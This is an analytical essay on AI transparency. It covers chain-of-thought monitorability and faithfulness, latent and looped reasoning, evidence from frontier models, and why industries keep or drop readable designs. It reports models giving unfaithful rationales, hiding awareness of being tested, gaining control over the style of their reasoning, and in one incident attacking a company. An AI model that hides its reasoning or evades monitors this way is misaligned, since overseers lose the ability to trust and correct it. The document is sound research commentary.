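If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a verifier would certify that program. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for a sorting program, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for an online shop.

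Some software comes with a usable specification. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues discuss translating a program from C into Rust, where the specification is that the new program behave like the old one, without certain security flaws. ARIA's leading candidate for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall, which protects connections over the internet. Ammann argues that trust in such cases depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit.

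Once an AI acts in the physical world, the proof also depends on the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is only 37 per cent. The checker in a car has the same weakness when its object list omits a pedestrian.

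There isn't even a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because people disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything. Bengio and colleagues would have their system estimate the probability of harm instead, but a learned model produces that estimate, so $q$ is no longer close to zero.

Ought's hardest tasks have no formal statement, and their outcomes arrive too late to train on. Lean can't check a forecast of a vaccine's effects in thirty years, and a general model that writes a persuasive forecast may only be good at persuasion. Anyone who has to act on the forecast now still has to examine its reasoning. The losses of fixed pipelines on SWE-bench are weak evidence about this case, because hidden tests decided every comparison there.

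## Will capable models go on reasoning in readable text?

Where no checker can test an answer, people have to judge the reasoning behind it. The strongest language models write much of their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. This chain of thought is their closest equivalent to the object list in a modular car, since people can read it and the model uses it to work out what comes next. But developers adopted it because it made models more capable, and it is not interpretable by construction because nothing in the design forces the whole computation through the text.

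### Why models write out their reasoning

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes reasoning in two steps. Given a question $q$, the model produces some reasoning $r$ and then an answer $a$:

$$r \sim p(r \mid q), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid q, r)$$

In a chain of thought, $r$ is a string of tokens, while in latent reasoning it stays in the model's activations and never becomes words. In both cases the answer depends on the question as well as on $r$, so the model has a bypass channel and may be able to answer without using $r$.

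On hard problems, a model can't keep all its reasoning out of the text, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. For example, a model might be given 1,000 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of another box, and asked which box it reaches if it starts at box 7 and follows 250 slips. If the model has 100 layers and can follow at most one slip per layer, it runs out of layers after 100 slips and has to write down the number it has reached, read it back in at the first layer and carry on. It needs to write at least two intermediate numbers, after slips 100 and 200. Changing either one will usually change the final answer, so these numbers pass the editing test. The other 247 intermediate results can stay out of the text, and the model could follow 50 slips without writing down any intermediate numbers.

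*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It describes readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for AI safety and lists four ways to lose it: the text could drift away from legible English, developers could train models on how the reasoning looks, other training could change it indirectly, or models could move to latent reasoning, which is not written out as text.

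### Is the text faithful?

The usual test of whether a chain of thought is faithful adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model chooses C with the hint and something else without it, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models mentioned the hint less often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easier MMLU.

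That need not contradict the argument that hard problems force reasoning into the text, because a hint makes a hard question easy if the model only has to copy a letter. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore used hints that took work, such as a sum whose result identifies the right letter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that both groups found the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Whether the model can reach its answer without writing out its reasoning therefore matters more than how hard the question is.

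Boppana and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in ordinary questions. They trained a small classifier to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal numbers while it was still writing. Stopping the model as soon as the classifier was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU, with similar accuracy, but only about 30 per cent on the hardest GPQA questions. On easy questions, the model wrote much of its text after it had settled on an answer.

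Training also affects faithfulness, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps or hurts. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open models by Young, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on training than on model size. It also cites a finding that reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Chen and colleagues had found that similar training raised faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU and 20 per cent on GPQA.

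Hint tests can detect only omissions that researchers set up in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic researchers used to look for others. They trained one language model to describe a target model's internal numbers in words, and a second to rebuild the numbers from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its written output didn't mention this. The explanations are post hoc, but the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

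A text can also be complete and easy to follow without being faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes scores for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Frontier models scored high on both in October 2025, but a high score doesn't establish that the text produced the answer, as with the driving models' reasons.

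### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, measures how informative the text is. A second language model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The second model's score is the share of real cases it identifies multiplied by the share of other cases it rules out. A model that identifies 80 per cent of the real cases and rules out 90 per cent of the others scores 0.72, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

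Longer reasoning generally scored higher, so a developer can pay for readability with computation. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its text is more informative, but the total computation is greater. OpenAI calls the difference a "monitorability tax". Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so for $N$ parameters and $T$ tokens the compute is about

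$$C \approx 2NT$$

As an invented example, suppose a model with 400 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while one with 100 billion needs 6,000. The smaller model then uses 1.5 times as much compute. That is far less than the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models, though this increase applies to every answer the developer serves and the user may wait longer. The extra compute also provides much less interpretability, because the network that writes the text stays opaque.

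### How latent reasoning works

Writing a token discards most of what the model has computed. A choice among 200,000 possible tokens carries at most about 18 bits, whereas an internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Researchers use latent reasoning to try to keep more of that information, and they have two main ways of doing it.

One is to feed the internal state back. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, reads the question as usual and computes the numbers from which it would normally choose a token. Instead of choosing one, it uses the numbers themselves as the next input. After a set number of these steps, it goes back to producing words and writes the answer. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), lightly simplified,

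$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $x$ is the question, $F$ the model, $h_t$ its final internal state and $e_{t+1}$ the next input. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the state unchanged. Training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with latent ones a few at a time.

A latent step doesn't commit the model to one word, so it can in principle represent several possible next steps at once, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains. Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with the GSM8K maths problems and with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require a search through many connections:

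| Method | GSM8K | Tokens or latent steps | ProsQA | Tokens or latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25 | 77.5% | 49 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8 | 97.0% | 14 |
| Coconut's staged training, but no latent steps | 21.6% | 2 | 95.5% | 8 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2 | 76.7% | 8 |

Coconut used about a third as many steps as written reasoning in both tests. It scored nearly nine points lower in maths and almost 20 points higher on the puzzles. But the model in the third row, which went through the same training without any latent steps, did almost as well on the puzzles, so most of that gain came from the training. *The Weight of Silence* argues something similar about chess, crediting a model's trained weights more than its latent scratchpad. In maths, Coconut's latent steps did help, but less than written ones.

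Later methods narrowed the gap. CODI (Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to solve each problem both in words and in latent steps. It pushes the model's internal state just before the latent answer towards the state that follows the written solution. At the size of GPT-2, CODI matched written reasoning on GSM8K with about a third of the steps. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes hybrids that stay partly readable by alternating between latent steps and text. It also proposes a method that saves tokens by reasoning in abstract symbols, which are discrete like words but unreadable to people.

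The other approach is to loop layers. If a model has $a$ layers before the loop, $b$ layers inside it and $c$ after it, and runs the loop $k$ times, its depth for each token is

$$\text{depth} = a + kb + c$$

If the 100-layer model in the box puzzle runs its middle 50 layers three times, its depth becomes $25 + 150 + 25 = 200$, and it needs to write down only one intermediate number instead of two. At a depth of 250 it would write none. The model still reasons in text when a problem needs more depth than it has, so looping gradually reduces the text it needs.

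Looping mainly saves memory, because the model stores the repeated layers only once. ByteDance's Ouro models, from October 2025, have up to 2.6 billion parameters and match ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. But they run their layers four times, so each token takes about as much computation as it would in an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model. An earlier looped model by Geiping and colleagues, with 3.5 billion parameters, kept improving on some tests until it used as much computation as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model.

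Feeding states back has a serious drawback in training, because each latent step depends on the result of the one before and the training program has to compute the steps in order. With written solutions, every token is available from the start, so the program can process all the positions in parallel. Text also makes reinforcement learning simpler, because the model can sample many different solutions and the program can calculate how likely each one was. Nobody has published a frontier-scale comparison in which fed-back states beat written reasoning, which is probably one reason text has lasted.

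### What frontier models do now

The clearest recent evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model uses looped layers. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny the report, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write out long chains of reasoning.

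According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chain of thought is usually less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it is shorter and more often empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap was smaller for longer ones, but a few differences remained. On one set of health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

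Astra can also change the style of its reasoning on request, which makes the text a less trustworthy record. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. None succeeded more than 15.4 per cent of the time, and in one open model the ability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Six months later, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. This time the ability increased during reinforcement learning, reversing the March trend within two model generations.

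The loops may not be the main cause. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the change in controllability. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Some changes of architecture do improve reasoning without text, but so does lower perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

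$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Human texts often skip steps, and a model that predicts them well probably has to work out the missing steps internally. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without written reasoning. Developers aim for lower perplexity in a base model, so a ban on looping would remove only part of the pressure toward unwritten reasoning.

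Evidence of the decline extends beyond one laboratory's own measurements. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. They found that many of the properties that let people follow a model's behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### How long will models need the text?

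Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half the questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. OpenAI cites tests by the UK institute which suggest that it may have grown about tenfold with Astra, an increase that would have taken more than three years at the earlier pace.

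If the two estimates are on the same scale, Astra can do about half an hour of human thinking without writing. An eight-hour day is 16 times as long, or four more doublings. Rebuilding the toolkit, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would take an engineer weeks, so doing that much thinking without writing is further off still. On this evidence, models will need written reasoning to solve long, connected problems for at least a few more years, unless there are more jumps like Astra's. But a long job may consist of many short steps, and a model that can do each one internally might leave a log of actions with little explanation between them.

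Developers have practical reasons to keep the text, which engineers use to work out why a model failed. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford's point that chains of thought were one of the few ways to reconstruct a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. But text is slow and expensive to generate, and customers are complaining about the price of frontier models. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

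Outsiders may not be able to see a model's reasoning even if it is readable. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues for protecting exact reasoning traces, since others could use them to copy a model's abilities. When Apollo Research tested Astra before release, it compared the model with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What developers have promised

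OpenAI has made the most specific commitments. It says it won't apply training pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier models, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach a model to write good-looking text regardless of what it computes. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, it has also committed to reporting measurements of readability and controllability in its system cards. This is close to what the position paper recommended, and the Astra card did record the decline. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed the paper, but that doesn't commit their employers.

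The promise about training has already been broken once, by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that a grader which could see the reasoning affected 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. According to the review, this could do harm without lowering the readability score, because a model might learn to leave out one rare kind of statement and otherwise write as before. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

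A complete ban on training the text might also rule out a way of improving it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning $R$ is informative about its output $A$. The standard measure, for a given question $Q$, is mutual information:

$$I(R; A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q)\big]$$

The value is high if the output is much easier to predict after reading the reasoning. This extra training helped in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it also made the reasoning of unaltered models more relevant to their answers. The method needs no human labels and no judge of how the text looks. However, a text that only states the answer also gets a high value, so the measure can't by itself guarantee that the text includes the reasoning steps.

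OpenAI lists training of this general kind among the remedies it is investigating, along with reading internal states directly. It says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the card gives no figure for the limit. The commitment also doesn't require those new ways to rely on readable reasoning, so OpenAI could honor it and still move to models that write much less.

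## What makes organisations adopt transparent designs?

Most organisations, including OpenAI, are largely free to decide how readable their AI systems should be. Lenders, mining companies and makers of voice assistants still use systems with readable parts, while developers of speech recognition, text translation and chess programs have mostly stopped using them.

### Lending

Since the 1970s, US law has required a lender that turns someone down to give its specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the law, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This comes close to a legal requirement for faithful explanations.

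A traditional credit scorecard makes the duty easy to meet, because it is an additive model that awards points for each factor. The commentary describes one acceptable way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor, $p_i$, with the average among people who only just passed, $\bar{p}_i$:

$$\text{shortfall}_i = \bar{p}_i - p_i$$

Suppose an applicant is 35 points short on payment history, 10 short on existing debt and 2 ahead on length of credit history. The lender cites payment history and debt as its reasons. In an opaque model, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender needs a post hoc tool to divide the score among the factors, and different tools can produce different reasons.

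The law doesn't forbid opaque models, though. The commentary accepts various methods of choosing which reasons to give and doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Upstart, an online lender, uses machine-learning models with more than a thousand variables under the same rules. The law has therefore been more reliable at making lenders give reasons than at keeping their models readable. Scorecards have probably lasted partly because additive models lose little accuracy on tabular data, so lenders have less to gain from switching.

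### Mining trucks

According to OpenAutonomy's *The Modular vs. End-to-End Debate*, modular pipelines are the dominant design for driverless vehicles in mines, including the systems sold by Caterpillar and Komatsu. Haul trucks follow routes set by a dispatcher, and the other vehicles and people on the site are known in advance. The list of objects that a modular pipeline passes to its planner rarely omits anything the planner needs, so switching to an end-to-end network would bring less benefit than it would in a city.

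An end-to-end system would have less data to learn from in mining, because mining fleets have only dozens or hundreds of vehicles. A pipeline also makes it easier to find faults and build a safety case, in mines as elsewhere.

OpenAutonomy campaigns for this design and offers no data for its estimate that classical planning covers at least 99 per cent of situations in a mine. It also argues that mine operators could buy perception from one supplier and planning from another, but this is more a possibility than current practice. A manufacturer can keep the interfaces between its modules private, and OpenAutonomy complains that mines are already locked in to their equipment suppliers.

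### Voice assistants

A voice assistant built as a pipeline, which speech researchers call a cascade, has a recogniser that turns speech into text, a language model that decides what to do and writes a reply, and a synthesiser that speaks it. The transcript passes the editing test, because changing an account number in it makes the language model look up a different account. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without requiring text in between.

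*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs on simulated calls to an airline, a personnel department and an IT help desk. A call passed on accuracy only if the assistant made exactly the right changes, followed policy and spoke details such as confirmation codes correctly.

| Measure | Seven pipelines | Three speech-to-speech models |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy pass rate | 50% | 47% |
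| Turn-taking score (out of 1) | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Average fall in completed tasks with a French accent and café noise | 19 points | Under 5 points |

The difference in accuracy between the best pipeline and the best speech-to-speech model is within the margin of error. Speech-to-speech models are much better at speaking at the right moment, which a transcript doesn't help with. The three most accurate pipelines took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool, such as a database lookup.

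The recogniser's mistakes also carry through the transcript to the rest of the pipeline. Pipelines that transcribed names and codes more accurately tended to complete a larger share of tasks (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). But an engineer can find a misheard code in the log. Bogavelli and colleagues had to transcribe the speech-to-speech models' audio afterwards to grade their replies.

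Speech-to-speech models did best in a harder test in September. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on simulated calls about electricity bills, each with two to four requests. The top four were all speech-to-speech models, which completed 38 to 45 per cent of calls, while the pipelines completed 17 to 36 per cent. Six of the eight pipelines used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The third-placed system, OpenAI's GPT-Live, is also partly modular, because it hands account lookups and changes to a separate text model.

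Pipelines were the cheapest systems to run, but a failed call has a cost too. If a system costs $c$ per call, completes a share $p$ of calls and leaves the rest to staff at a cost of $H$ each, the average cost is

$$c + (1-p)H$$

LiveKit's pipeline cost 7.7 cents per call and completed 29.4 per cent of calls. The leader, Grok Voice, cost 21 cents per call and completed 44.7 per cent. Grok becomes the cheaper choice if a failed call costs the organisation more than about 87 cents, and a few minutes of an employee's time would cost more than that. A modest performance gap can therefore outweigh a large difference in running costs.

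A pipeline lets a buyer replace one part at a time. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), an easier test from July, a pipeline built with the Pipecat software scored best, completing 71 per cent of calls. Replacing its models with NVIDIA's lowered that to 43 per cent. In the September test, a Pipecat system with nearly the same parts as the July winner came last. Meyer and colleagues, who work for the company that built the test platform, caution that the tasks and settings had both changed, so the fall can't be attributed to harder calls alone.

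### Speech translation

In speech translation, a pipeline transcribes speech and then translates the text. These systems have done well at IWSLT, a yearly conference that runs translation contests. Every entry in its 2024 offline track was a pipeline, according to *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025). Pipelines performed best in 2025, and *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) gives this as one reason a research group in Valencia entered one in 2026.

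The group's paper for the 2025 contest attributes the advantage largely to training data. Developers have plenty of transcribed speech and translated text, which a pipeline can learn from separately, but few recordings paired with translations. As in driving, this advantage should shrink as developers find other ways to train direct models.

There are signs that this has begun. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 speech translation systems and found pipelines the most reliable overall. Human judges gave the best pipeline 81.7 out of 100, a language model that takes in speech directly 80.4, and a specialised direct translator 78.3. But the first two contained different language models. A direct model from the Qwen3 family beat the best pipeline built around a Qwen3 language model in five of seven comparisons. None of its leads reached two points on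 the automatic score, the gap at which people agree with the score's ranking about 90 per cent of the time.

The readable transcript had mixed effects on robustness. In noise, recognisers often invented words, and the language model couldn't check them because it never received the audio. But pipelines did better on emotional speech, even though a transcript might lose useful information, and most handled long talks well. For spoken output, *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports that end-to-end systems sound considerably more natural when translating out of English, but that the ranking for translation quality depends on the test set and the measure.

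### Where readable parts gave way

Older speech recognisers used one model to match sounds to phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), a dictionary to turn phonemes into words, and another model to choose likely word sequences. In 2017, Chiu and colleagues at Google reported that a single end-to-end network got 5.6 per cent of words wrong on voice searches, compared with 6.7 per cent for their best conventional system. By 2019 Google had also fitted an end-to-end recogniser into 80 megabytes on a phone, while the search graph of a conventional one took up about 2 gigabytes.

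Text translation changed more abruptly. Phrase-based systems stored tables of matching phrases with probabilities, which an engineer could look up and correct. In 2016, Wu and colleagues at Google had people judge translations of simple sentences, and reported that a neural network made 60 per cent fewer errors on average than the company's phrase-based system.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, used to score positions with hand-written terms for features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network to do this instead and measured a gain of about 90 points on the Elo scale. The expected share of points for a player rated $\Delta$ points above the opponent is

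$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so the new version would score about 63 per cent against the old one. In 2024 the developers removed the hand-written evaluation completely. Stockfish's search, which decides which moves to examine, is still ordinary code, so only part of the program became opaque.

### Which factors mattered?

| Field | Outcome | Performance gap | Other uses of the readable part |
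|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Lasted | Small on tables | Reasons for applicants and regulators |
| Mining trucks | Lasted | Small, according to an advocate | Fault-finding and safety cases |
| Speech translation | Still competing | Small | Reuse of separately trained parts |
| Voice assistants | Still competing, but behind on harder calls | Small for accuracy in one test, large for turn-taking | Account lookups and call logs |
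| Speech recognition | Mostly replaced | 16% fewer errors | Few |
| Text translation | Replaced | 60% fewer errors | Few |
| Chess evaluation | Replaced | About 90 Elo points | Few |

In speech recognition, translation and chess, where developers replaced readable parts, users cared about the final transcript, translation or move, and they could judge it without knowing how the program had produced it. Developers stopped using phonemes and chess terms as interfaces even though this vocabulary had hardly changed in decades. Ease of repair didn't keep readable parts in use either, although adding a new name to a pronunciation dictionary is much simpler than retraining a network.

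The size of the performance gap doesn't fully explain adoption either. A 16 per cent reduction in errors was enough to change speech recognition, where the user usually loses only a few seconds to a mistake. In lending and mining, the readable part does work that someone would otherwise have to do another way. Seven hand-picked fields can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that organisations keep readable structure when it has a use of its own and the performance gap is small.

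General AI meets these conditions only in part. The performance gap is small for written reasoning, which still makes models more capable, but very large for weight-sparse networks. Errors can be expensive, but often for somebody other than the developer, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. That weakens the developer's incentive to adopt a more transparent design. Easier repair is a stronger reason to adopt one, because retraining a general model to fix a fault can disturb any of its many other uses.

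The vocabulary for a general model is harder to settle than one for lending or mining, because nobody can list in advance every concept the model will need. Even Steerling's large library covers little besides topics. Ordinary language is the most flexible readable format. It already connects the parts of a voice pipeline and carries a reasoning model's intermediate steps, so developers of general AI are more likely to keep it than any other interface. Gao and colleagues describe a similar move among interpretable language models, from rigid structures that people define to more flexible ones that training shapes.

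### Does competition favour less constrained systems?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that it does. The essay is about autonomy rather than transparency, and compares "tool AIs", which give advice for people to carry out, with "agent AIs", which act by themselves.

The economic half of the argument is that people become the slowest step. If a person's review takes up a share $h$ of the time for each decision, then however fast the rest becomes,

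$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{h}$$

If staff account for half of a trading firm's delay, the firm can never become more than twice as fast without removing them. People may also eventually make the results worse. According to Gwern, wins in chess games between human-computer teams increasingly came from the human partners' mistakes from around 2007.

The other half of the argument concerns intelligence. An agent can choose which data to learn from, when to run an experiment and how long to think about a problem. It can also give advice without acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument has the same form as the earlier inequality for driving interfaces and the same limitation, which is that training may not find the best system. Gwern accepts that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

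The economic half of the argument is weaker when applied to transparency. A readable design causes this delay only if someone has to read the output before the system acts. Engineers can instead read a log after a failure, and an automatic checker can test a path in milliseconds. The argument about intelligence applies better, because a system free to use any internal format could in principle choose a readable one whenever that worked best.

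One reply is that organisations can choose how much autonomy to give a system. Trading firms, for example, run some of the most autonomous programs in commercial use but tightly limit what those programs may do. Another reply is that language models get most of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, which requires no agency. The growth of reinforcement learning has weakened this argument.

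*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that developers are building agents because users want them and they make business sense. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure for it to continue. Lending is a useful test of that prediction. After some fifty years of competition, US lenders still have to give reasons for denying credit, but competition has led some of them to use models that make those reasons harder to work out.

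### What the law asks of AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they designed and trained them. The documentation must describe the architecture accurately, but the Act allows opaque architectures. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and run evaluations, including adversarial tests. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

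The voluntary code of practice that accompanies these rules comes slightly closer to rewarding readable reasoning. It lists chain-of-thought transparency among the emerging safety measures a developer might use, but developers can choose others instead.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, create more demand for explanations. They require systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and they let people significantly affected by certain decisions ask for the main elements of those decisions. A company could try to meet such a request with a post hoc explanation, as in US lending.

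The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, relies on oversight of the companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

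Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms to third parties caused by their models' unintended actions.

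None of the measures in these accounts gives a transparent architecture an advantage over an opaque one that passes the same tests. Liability could do so indirectly, by giving developers a financial reason to find faults before they cause harm. But a developer could also respond by testing more or buying insurance, and would probably choose the cheapest option. Auditors could create a stronger incentive if they demanded less evidence from developers whose systems they could read. The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system suggests that regulators will also accept extensive evidence about behaviour.

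### Are customers paying for transparency?

Investment in language models that are interpretable by construction has been small. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that Guide Labs, which makes Steerling, had raised $9 million in its first large funding round and planned to build a larger model and sell access to it. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining and adjusting ordinary trained networks, announced funding rounds of $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. Two start-ups are weak evidence about a market, but a tool that works on existing models has a commercial advantage because customers can keep the model they already use, whereas a customer of Guide Labs has to accept a less capable one.

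Sales of voice pipelines are better evidence that companies will pay for systems with readable parts. ElevenLabs, Deepgram and Vapi sell them as finished products. The pipelines produce a transcript of each call by design, but customers may buy them mainly for the low prices or the choice of voices. If so, they could switch to speech-to-speech models once those cost less per completed call, and generate transcripts separately for their records.
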